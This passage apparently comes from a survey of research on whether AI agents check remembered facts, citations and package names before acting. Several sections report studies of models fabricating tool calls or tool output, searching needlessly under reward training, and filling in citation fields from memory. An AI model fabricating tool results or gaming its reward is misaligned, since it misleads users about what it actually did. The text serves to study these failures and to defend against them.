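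The third policy in the table is a fairer comparison for AMV-Guard. It used the same error estimates but chose its checks in advance instead of reconsidering after each result. Like AMV-Guard, it approved no harmful actions, so AMV-Guard's main advantage was a 33.9% lower cost. With two other models proposing the actions, the savings were 42.3% and 58.9%, again with no harmful approvals. But with one of those models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard completed only 70.16% of tasks, compared with 74.79% for the policy that chose its checks in advance.

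The zero counts only harm that AMV-Guard could have prevented by judging the memories correctly. When harm from mistakes in planning or in understanding the request is included, 7.03% of all runs caused harm. The test also gave AMV-Guard the reliability of each check, which a real agent often wouldn't know. If most of an agent's memories were correct, unlike in this test, checking everything would waste more effort and acting without checking would do less harm.

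In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It approved harmful actions in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases and in none of the high-loss cases. So whoever sets the losses also decides which harms the program will tolerate. If they set the loss from deleting a database too low, AMV-Guard could follow its rule perfectly and still allow the deletion.

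The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the researchers tested only the part of AMV-Guard that decides whether to check, and combined everything an action depended on into one claim with one check. AMV-Guard approved harmful actions in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% for always proceeding and 6.32% for always verifying. Its checking cost was much lower than that of always verifying (2.090 compared with 5.600), and it completed 28% of tasks compared with 11%. But always proceeding completed 35.5%, and AMV-Guard allowed only 70.53% of the safe actions. With just 100 tasks, each run with both correct and outdated memories, the margins of error are too wide to tell whether AMV-Guard or always verifying is safer.

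### Memories that were true when the agent saved them

An agent can reasonably skip a check it remembers already making, but a change elsewhere can make the old result wrong. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of AMV-Guard's developers, describes an agent that verified a software library called grouse and saved a note that it had passed. The result depended on a model that the library uses, and the model depended on a signing key. Many sessions later, the user mentioned that the key had been revoked but didn't name the library. When the user asked the agent to publish grouse, the agent therefore found the old note and published without checking.

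The note was accurate when the agent wrote it, so this isn't confabulation, and the note's age or source wouldn't have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in 60 simulated histories, which ended in 720 requests to publish software, research or manufactured parts. An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. The rate was 55% when the original failure was one step away and 71% when three or more steps away. The agent published only 1.2% of the items that had themselves failed and were named directly in the notice.

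The agent, which ran on GPT-6-luna, mostly lacked the information it needed. When it relied on an outdated note and nothing it had retrieved mentioned the original failure, it published 645 of 657 items. When the retrieved text did mention the failure, it still published 199 of 318. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on outdated memories, also found that models can recognise that a memory is out of date without acting on the new information. The best model answered 55.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly.

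The proposed remedy, Tether, saves each result with the exact versions of the things it depends on. When the agent retrieves the result, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything it finds has failed or has a newer version, the program marks the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, and it made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every old result after any failure was equally safe for these items but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

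Tether works only if the model that writes the notes records the links. In the main test, users stated what each item depended on in the same message that asked for its verification. The agent published 9.4% of the affected items when users stated this in an earlier session, and 22.1% when they stated it afterwards. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model that missed many links and failures, the agent published 30% even in the main test. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if even one mistake would be unacceptable.

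### Do needless lookups hold a model back?

A check takes time and money. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that needless checks also do long-term harm, because an agent that regularly uses tools for tasks it could do alone will stop improving at those tasks. Under their framework, the Theory of Agent, an agent should use an external tool only when it can't complete a task reliably by reasoning over what it already has.

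Their argument is about how models learn. Developers often reward an agent for a correct final answer, regardless of how it got there. A reliable tool makes that reward easy to earn, so the agent gets little practice at reasoning without the tool, and training does little to strengthen that reasoning. The paper doesn't test this with an experiment. The argument also applies only during training. An agent whose weights don't change can't lose ability by looking up a package name, unless a developer later trains a model on that session.

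Other studies give mixed evidence. *SE-Bench* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) renamed NumPy's functions to create a package that no model could have seen, then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of its use. A model trained with the documentation in view later solved none of the test problems without it, while one trained with the documentation removed solved 39.6% of the problems that needed a single function. So a model might not memorise what it can read during training. But these facts were new to the model, while the Theory of Agent is about looking up things a model already knows.

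*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen3 model got worse at mathematics without tools after training only on examples of solving problems with code. Its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. When it had no tool, it still wrote programs, made up their output and often ran out of space before answering. Adding examples without tools to the training brought accuracy back to 49.0%, so the choice of examples caused much of the loss.

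Three other studies count against a general rule. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models for answering questions about images with a zoom tool. Most of the improvement came from the models getting better without the tool. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that could never use tools in training finished about 1% less accurate than one that used them early on and then stopped. The models in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) learned to use tools selectively and did as well as before on standard tests without tools. That last result shows neither a loss nor a gain in ability, so it doesn't rule out stagnation.

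Training with tools can weaken a model's own ability, but it doesn't have to. There is better evidence that using tools can immediately lower accuracy. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower when given tools for simple mathematics problems that it could already solve. The researchers suggest that the extra text from the tools interfered with its reasoning. A full estimate of a check's downsides should include the chance that it makes a correct answer wrong.

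The rule in Theory of Agent also leaves out the harm from a mistake. It tells an agent to use a tool whenever its confidence is below some threshold, which can differ between agents. But the right threshold also depends on the action, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a check costs $1 and is always right, and declining to act costs $10. The agent should then act without checking only if it is at least 90% confident when a mistake costs $20, 99% when it costs $110, and 99.9% when it costs $1,010.

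### Where the chance of error comes from

All these calculations require an estimate of how likely a remembered claim is to be wrong. AMV-Guard bases its estimate on the claim's age, how trustworthy its source is, how many other records support or contradict it, and the confidence attached to it. A simple statistical model trained on past cases combines these into a probability, and a further step calibrates it.

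A recollection from a model's weights has no date or recorded source, so the agent could estimate the chance that it's false from how often similar recollections are. In Churilov's test, for example, about 4.5% of the packages that models named didn't exist. Suppose looking up a name costs one cent and always gives the right answer, and finding a replacement for a nonexistent package costs $1. The lookup is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $1.22. When a check is cheap and reliable, a rough estimate of the error rate may be enough.

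Overconfidence is costly when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose, as before, that the address has a 10% chance of being wrong and the check is right 95% of the time, but the agent believes the address has only a 1% chance of being wrong. It would then go ahead without checking whenever a mistake costs less than about $167, instead of $25. If a mistake costs $150, the agent expects to lose $1.50 by going ahead, but it loses $15 on average, compared with $3.15 if it had checked. If a mistake costs $5,000, it checks the address and sends the parcel if the check confirms it, at an average cost of $27.40. With the right estimate, it would have declined to send the parcel, at a cost of $10.

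Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in ToolSandbox when they replaced AMV-Guard's calibrated estimates with the original confidence figures. The program made no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.83% of cases, almost as often as if it had always proceeded. Fitting the estimates on a tenth of the training data reduced this to 3.40%, but the program also blocked 14% of the safe actions. With half of the data, it approved every safe action and no harmful ones. These figures cover only the first action the agent proposed in each case.

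Even well-calibrated estimates can't help with a claim the program fails to detect. In tests with unfamiliar kinds of tools, AMV-Guard found 95.91% of the critical claims and approved harmful actions in 8.23% of cases. With unfamiliar subject areas, it found 92.45% of the critical claims and approved harmful actions in 15.19% of cases. It had no estimate for the claims it missed, so in effect it treated them as certain.

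## Which checks catch a false recollection?

An agent needs a check that won't repeat the original mistake. If a model recalls the wrong author for a paper, asking it again may repeat the error because both answers come from the same weights. A database record doesn't depend on those weights, so a lookup can expose errors that the model would make every time. But many lookups establish only that something exists, and a real paper or package can still be the wrong one. In a test from February 2026, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60% to 30%. On research questions, about three quarters of the remaining unsupported claims cited a real source.

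### Asking again and comparing the answers

When a model has learned a fact, it tends to give the same answer each time, while invented details often change. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a check based on this difference. The check generates several responses to the same request, with some randomness, and measures how well they agree. It needs only the text, so it works on models whose activations outsiders can't see.

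*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a simple check. The model first answers with the randomness turned off, then gives several more answers with it turned up. The program uses only the later answers to estimate how probable the words of the first answer are. If the first answer dates a library to 2016 and the others say 2014, 2017 and 2019, the year gets a low probability, which is a warning that it may be wrong.

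Comparing words can raise false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model or a similar tool groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other.
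3. A program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is the semantic entropy. In its simplest form, it is

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven fall in one group, two in another and one in a third, it is about 1.16. If all ten differ, it is about 3.32.

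A model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy detects this kind of inconsistency by grouping repeated answers by meaning and measuring how much they vary. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. The method also makes grouping mistakes. When some answers gave the full date on which a television service started and others gave only the year, it put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

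Agreement is quite a good test for citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that when a model gave a title in only one of three attempts, it matched a real publication 28.6% of the time. Agreement between models was more informative. Titles that only one model gave were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that at least three models gave. However, accepting only shared titles would discard real but little-known papers, which few models are likely to name.

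### Errors that come back

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, and they don't expect their method to catch errors that a model learned from false training data.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but as many or more that recurred. All four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on the recurring errors. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 50, and 20 of each model's errors recur. Comparing repeated answers could catch at most 80% of the small model's errors and 60% of the larger one's.

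A second model can help, because models often differ in which errors they repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection of recurring errors by also giving a probe another model's activations. But the second model has to be different enough from the first. To compare models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* divided the number of titles that two models shared by the number that at least one of them gave. The result was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Models from different companies can also agree on something false. All five that Churilov tested invented 104 of the same package names.

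### Having the model question its own claims

A program can check an answer by asking about its individual claims instead of repeating the original question. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model then asks where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and removes her name.

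In the better versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, because a model that reads its own earlier error tends to repeat it. In the most thorough version, the model answers each question separately, so that one answer can't influence another.

The method raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36% when Llama 65B was asked to name people of a certain profession born in a certain city. It removed most of the wrong names, cutting the average per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also removed about a third of the correct ones, which fell from 0.59 to 0.38 per answer.

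This can work when a model knows a fact but didn't use it in the draft, as with Clinton's birthplace, but it helps much less when the model doesn't know the fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) ran all four steps on four newer models without any tools. The share of wrong answers fell only from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecular formulas and rose from 5.8% to 6.0% for the symmetry groups of crystals. The method didn't improve answers about the energy needed to form a compound. The paper attributes these results to the model's inability to supply a reference value it lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may even confirm a wrong answer, which could make an agent more willing to act on it.

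In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested a related check for references, borrowed from police interviews in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. They had each model list 1,000 titles on computer science topics and searched the web for the exact titles. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles. They then asked the model directly whether each work existed, ten times, and counted how often it said yes. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name who wrote the work in three separate sessions and then estimate how much the lists of names overlapped.

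For GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. The indirect question worked better for the weaker models, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model.

The indirect question failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. All three times it was asked who wrote that book, it named the people who wrote a real one, *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper whose authors the model doesn't remember, which was common in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and note that a publication index would be more accurate.

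### Looking up a bibliography entry

Access to an index doesn't guarantee a correct reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (April 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked it to write an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a format that stores each detail of a reference in a separate field.

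The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. The table shows the share of correct fields for all papers, for popular papers from 2010 to 2022, and for papers from 2025 and 2026:

| Field | All papers | Popular | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
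| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI, a permanent identifier | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The accuracy figures for authors are too high, because the test compared only the first author's surname, which was in the prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. However, most of the errors were omissions, which do less harm than inventions because a reader can see that a field is missing. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and made up 1.8%. Another 3.5% were partly right, and 1.0% belonged to a different paper or version.

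The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, so failing to search explains few of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch think a model often finds the right paper and then fills in the fields from memory instead of copying them. The search tools don't show whether this happened. The gap between popular and recent papers fits the explanation, but it has other causes too. GPT-5's training data ended before 2025, yet its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers. The researchers attribute this drop to the time search engines take to index new papers.

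They then added a repair step with clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from publishers' and libraries' databases. In one version, the model could call clibib while it wrote the entry. In the other, the model finished its draft first. An ordinary program then fetched the record, checked that the title roughly matched, and gave both to the model to reconcile without any tools. These are the shares of correct fields:

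| Model | Web search only | clibib while writing | clibib after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

The separate repair step raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the model used clibib while writing. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating the search from the revision makes the model's task easier. That is plausible, but the separate step also had the advantage of looking up each paper by the web address or identifier in the benchmark's own records. A model using clibib had to find the paper first, and an agent working from memory would have to do the same.

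The repair fully corrected 57.9% of the entries with one or two wrong fields, but only two of the 14 entries in which at least three fields came from a different paper or version. This is partly because the model was instructed to keep its draft if the two titles didn't match. That rule stops a bad lookup from overwriting a correct draft, but it also prevents the repair of a draft that describes the wrong paper. The researchers suggest comparing the author, the year and the journal or conference, since these are usually all wrong when a model has the wrong paper.

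A reference checker can also mistake real references for invented ones. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers didn't exist. When the researchers read the references from the papers' source files instead, the rate for 50 surveys was about 0.14%. The original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. When invented references are this rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of real references, it would raise about seven false alarms for every invented reference.

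### A real source that doesn't support the claim

A bibliography entry can be correct even if the paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested both, using 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, each followed by two further questions from a model playing the user. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A separate model then found the sources, read their full text where it could, and judged whether each source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination.

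Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without web search. For the first three areas, the table gives the share of sampled claims that failed. For coding, where citations are rare, it gives the share of responses with an invented package, import or function call:

| Area | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
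| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot with research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with coding, where error rates rose slightly, possibly by chance. Newer models have replaced both, so the specific rates are probably out of date.

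For the research questions, the researchers also reported the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, Opus 4.5 rarely cited a source that didn't exist. But 29.6% of its claims failed, and about 23% of all its claims failed even though the source was real and correctly described. Checking only that a source is real and correctly described would miss about three quarters of the failures for Opus 4.5 and almost nine in ten for GPT-5.2.

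In one example, a response cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrongly described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, their answers must not change over time. An agent would have to read the paper to notice the error, but Fan and colleagues point out that the models often couldn't open papers stored as PDFs.

Even people find it harder to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. On about 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with two human readers 97.0% of the time about whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim, so the table's second column is less certain than its first. A claim that fails may still be true, since another source might support it.

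In a long conversation, an early check can also prevent a model from repeating its errors. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later responses.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, the models declined to answer more often when a paper or artwork was made up than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. The fact that a model answers is therefore weak evidence that it has the details right, and obscure real works may need a lookup more than invented ones do.

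### Packages that exist but are the wrong ones

A registry lookup reliably identifies a package name that nobody has registered, but it can't show that a registered package is safe or is the one the agent needs. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector with a second layer meant to address this limitation. The first layer looks up each name in PyPI, the Python registry. If the name exists, the second layer examines the name itself and the package's registry description.

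In August 2026, Raj and Sahu reported running the detector on code from two Llama models, mostly written in response to 300 requests. More than a third of the requests were designed to provoke invented package names. The detector flagged 179 of the 823 names it found. Of those, 89 didn't exist. The other 90 were already registered, so they would have passed a registry lookup, but Raj and Sahu describe them as poor lookalikes of well-known projects.

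Fewer than half of the invented packages may have been traps, because the detector took many names from import statements, which don't always use the package's name. The most common flag, 36 of the 90, was for "pil", but code that uses the image library Pillow correctly imports it as `PIL`. The import names faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage also differ from their package names, and together these six names account for 54 of the 90 flags. The code may have been correct in many of these cases. The danger would come later, if an agent saw `import PIL` and ran `pip install pil`. The researchers also didn't inspect every registered package, so some may be legitimate small projects.

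The detector had a list of 24 import names and their packages, but it was designed to use the list only when a name was missing from the registry. If it had checked the list first, an attacker could have registered a package called cv2 and passed it off as opencv-python, the real package that programmers import under that name.

The second layer is a classifier trained on ten features, such as the length of the name and its similarity to popular packages. Two features provide 82% of its information: the number of maintainers and whether the description links to a GitHub project. A rule that flags only packages with no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did as well as the classifier, but the test sets were small, with between 2 and 12 invented names for each model. An attacker could also easily evade the rule by adding a link. And PyPI often doesn't show outsiders who maintains a package,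 so an honest small project could look suspicious.

When Llama 3.1 8B kept producing flagged names, the program passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which failed on 71 of 85 these requests. Raj and Sahu attribute this to the models' shared training and recommend a second model from another family, but they didn't test one. Changing models also wouldn't prevent a false alarm about a name such as pil, because any model that wrote correct code would use the same name.

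*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) gives each flag a probability instead of a verdict. The researchers collected 1,734 programs from six models. In the 1,134 written for ordinary tasks, they found no invented packages after allowing for differences between import names and package names. These tasks mostly involved well-known libraries, which may be why the result is so much better than Churilov's.

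The other 600 programs were responses to requests for obscure or invented libraries. For these, the researchers also flagged packages that were less than 180 days old and had incomplete descriptions. This added ten flags, all for two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. The detector gave each flag a probability of about 30%, which is high enough to justify human review but too low to justify blocking the package automatically. Hillah and colleagues stress that they don't consider either package malicious.

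A registry lookup can confirm that a package exists, but not that it can do the task. When asked for a program that used pyzenith to group similar data points, all six models imported it. The import would pass a registry lookup because the package exists. However, pyzenith is described as a way to speed up machine learning models, and nothing in the description suggests that it can group data points.

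A benchmark's scoring can hide this problem. This test counted a name as real if the registry contained it, so all ten extra flags counted as false alarms and lowered the detector's score. If a benchmark treats every existing package as correct, a detector gets no credit for flagging a real package that is wrong for the job.

### Documentation and trial runs

Documentation can show what a registry can't, such as which package to install, what a parameter does and whether a deletion is permanent. But an agent has to open the page for the right version and then apply it correctly, which the models Ashik and colleagues tested often failed to do.

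An agent can test a remembered function without relying on anyone's description by calling it in an isolated copy of the project. This would expose most invented functions at once, but not a deprecated function that still runs. A trial run can also miss an error if the copy differs from the real system in a relevant way. In the Valkey trials by Kaya and colleagues, the command worked as intended but ran on the wrong database, so a successful trial run elsewhere would not have revealed the mistake. To catch it, the agent would have had to query the live connection for its current database, which changes no data.

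Installing a package can run its publisher's code, so an agent should try an unfamiliar one only in an environment without passwords, access tokens or valuable files.

### One package name through every check

Suppose an agent is writing a program that uses FAISS, a library for searching large collections of numerical data, and recalls that the install command is `pip install faiss`. The packages it needs are faiss-cpu and faiss-gpu. But correct programs contain the line `import faiss`, and Raj and Sahu found that somebody had registered a separate package named faiss.

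If the model generated the command ten times, it would probably give the same answer each time, because the name faiss appears in so much correct code. The semantic entropy would be close to zero. Chain-of-Verification would help only if a more specific question, such as which package provides the faiss module, led the model to recall faiss-cpu. A second model was probably trained on much of the same code, so its agreement would add little evidence.

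A registry lookup would find a package called faiss and approve it, but the detector's second layer flagged the name, estimating a 57% chance that it was fake. That is enough to make an agent look further, though the publisher could probably avoid the flag by adding a link to GitHub.

A web search would probably find the project's own page, but it might also return an old tutorial with the wrong command, or the lookalike's page. Even after finding the right page, the agent could still write the name it remembered, as the models in the bibliography test seem to have done. Copying the command from the project's installation instructions would correct the name, but the instructions might not mention that a particular version has a security flaw.

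Finally, the agent could install the package in an isolated environment and run a small search with a known answer. This would expose a package that was empty, broken or unrelated to FAISS, but not one that contained a working copy of the library along with malicious code.

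## Can checking before acting be trained?

Developers can train a model to check what it remembers before acting, instruct it to do so, or have software run the check whether or not the model asks for it. Training has reduced needless searches and made models say "I don't know" more often, but mostly in small models that answer factual questions. The researchers did not test whether these habits carry over to actions such as installing a package or deleting a database. In a simulated set of everyday apps, written instructions and an enforced check together raised the share of hard tasks that GPT-5-mini completed from 42.0% to 62.6%. The instructions alone produced most of that gain.

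### How a reward sets the habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring determines how confident a model should be before it skips a lookup, even if nobody chose a threshold.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0, each lookup subtracts 0.1 points, and a lookup leads to a right answer 95% of the time. Let p be the chance that the model's recollection is right. Answering from memory then scores p points on average, and looking the answer up scores 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. The model should therefore look the answer up whenever p is below 0.85.

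If an error scores −1, answering from memory earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The lookup still leads to an error 5% of the time, so it earns 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.80. The two are equal when 2p − 1 = 0.80, so the threshold is p = 0.90.

If an error scores −9, answering from memory earns p − 9 × (1 − p), or 10p − 9, and the lookup earns 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.40. The threshold is then 0.94. For any penalty L, it is

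threshold = 0.95 − 0.1/(1 + L)

The threshold never reaches 0.95, because a model gains nothing by replacing a recollection with a less reliable lookup. If the model can also decline for 0 points, declining scores better on average than looking the answer up when the penalty is above 17, because the lookup's average score is then negative.

The threshold also depends on how many points a lookup deducts. If it deducts none, the threshold is 0.95 whatever the penalty for errors, so the model should look up almost everything. If a lookup deducts 0.5 points and errors score 0, the threshold falls to 0.45, and the model should answer from memory even with only a 50% chance of being right.

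### What happens when only correct answers count

Developers of search agents commonly reward correct final answers without penalizing searches. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way in *SAAS*. By training step 50, it searched in almost every attempt. Later, about half of its searches came after it had found enough information to answer.

The same kind of reward discourages a model from admitting failure. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to search. Each model answered 80 questions that required several facts each. The training raised the share of right answers from 41.25% to 51.25%, but "I don't know" replies fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. Wrong answers therefore rose from 40% to about 45%, which is only about four more wrong answers out of 80.

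Training can also make a model invent tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, asked models for things that only a particular tool could provide, such as the current time in a town, and withheld the tool. Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. Reinforcement learning on tool use, with written reasoning required before acting, raised the rate to 90.2%. The same training without the written reasoning raised it to only 41.4%. Training on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised the rate.

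The effect was smaller in the newer Qwen3-8B, where turning on reasoning raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%. But when the model had an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the large increase in Qwen2.5-7B, because the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better.

Yin and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage by training the model to prefer saying that a tool was missing over inventing one, and using an available tool over refusing. The rate of invention fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. One method tested on one model is too little evidence for their conclusion that reducing invention unavoidably reduces ability, and other training methods have had smaller losses.

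### Learning from examples

A developer can show a model when to use a tool instead of rewarding it for doing so. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 3,000 questions that mix things a model usually knows with things it usually doesn't. A question might depend on who runs Apple, which rarely changes, and on the company's newest chip, which changes often. GPT-4o divided each question into steps, marked the steps that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. The tools could run code, search the web or ask the user. The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on these examples.

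The trained models made 24% fewer tool calls on average and scored 37% higher than the best alternative for each model. Much of the improvement came from asking users about vague requests. After training, Mistral 7B recovered 74% of the most important missing details, up from 49%. Changes in mathematics accuracy ranged from a 5.5-point gain to a 6.25-point loss.

The habit carried over to some new questions. On MINTQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls fell from 4.03 to 1.06 per question, and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of questions on which it used a tool unnecessarily fell from 66% to 38%. On the harder problems in MATH, that share barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%, even though Qian and colleagues had trained the model on problems of that kind.

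All five models learned from the same labels, so the labels couldn't reflect differences in what each model knew. The models may have learned which kinds of question usually need a tool. That helps with a question about the newest chip, but it wouldn't help an agent notice that it had misremembered one parameter of a familiar function.

### When to reward restraint

Reinforcement learning can use the model's own successes and failures instead of fixed labels. In BAPO, the model attempts each question eight times and can search up to three times per attempt. An answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it matches the correct one. "I don't know" scores 0.5, but only if none of the eight attempts produced a correct answer.

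Even with that condition, the reward caused a problem early in training. The model still failed many hard questions, and it stopped trying to solve them because "I don't know" was an easy way to earn half a point. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the reward off until accuracy stopped improving, except when "I don't know" fell below 5% of replies. They then switched it on, but withheld it on questions where at least half of the eight answers differed, because the model was still trying different solutions.

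They tested each of these restrictions on a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right, of all questions | Right, of questions answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Always | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| Only if every attempt failed | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Also limited by training stage | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Also withheld when answers vary | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

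With all the restrictions, the model gave almost as many right answers as it did without the reward and declined a sixth of the questions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of wrong answers fell from about 48% to 36% across four test sets, while the share of right answers fell only from 51.7% to 50.5%. Training used 5,000 questions, far fewer than the 19,000 and 90,000 used to train two earlier search agents.

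Most of the refusals were sensible, since a model trained only for correct answers failed on 77% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO model declined. But BAPO trains a model to admit that its search has failed, not to decide whether to search. A constant reward of 0.5 for declining also sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, which would be far too low for an agent about to delete something.

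SAAS addresses the decision to search. The main difficulty is that what a model can answer without searching changes during training. Between steps 100 and 300 of one run, the share of questions it could answer this way rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. Labels made before training would therefore be wrong for many questions by the end. With a fixed penalty for every search, the model began to avoid searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed at around step 250.

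Tang and colleagues instead have the current model attempt each question both with and without a search tool. If at least two attempts without the tool succeed, the model loses points for every search on that question. If only attempts with the tool succeed, it loses points only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. If that number is two, for example, an attempt that used three searches is penalized for one. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, so a model can't gain by giving a wrong answer with fewer searches. As in BAPO, the penalties begin only after accuracy stops improving.

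These are the averages over seven sets of questions for Qwen2.5-7B. Search-R1 and HiPRAG are earlier ways to train search agents:

| Training method | Right answers | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough |
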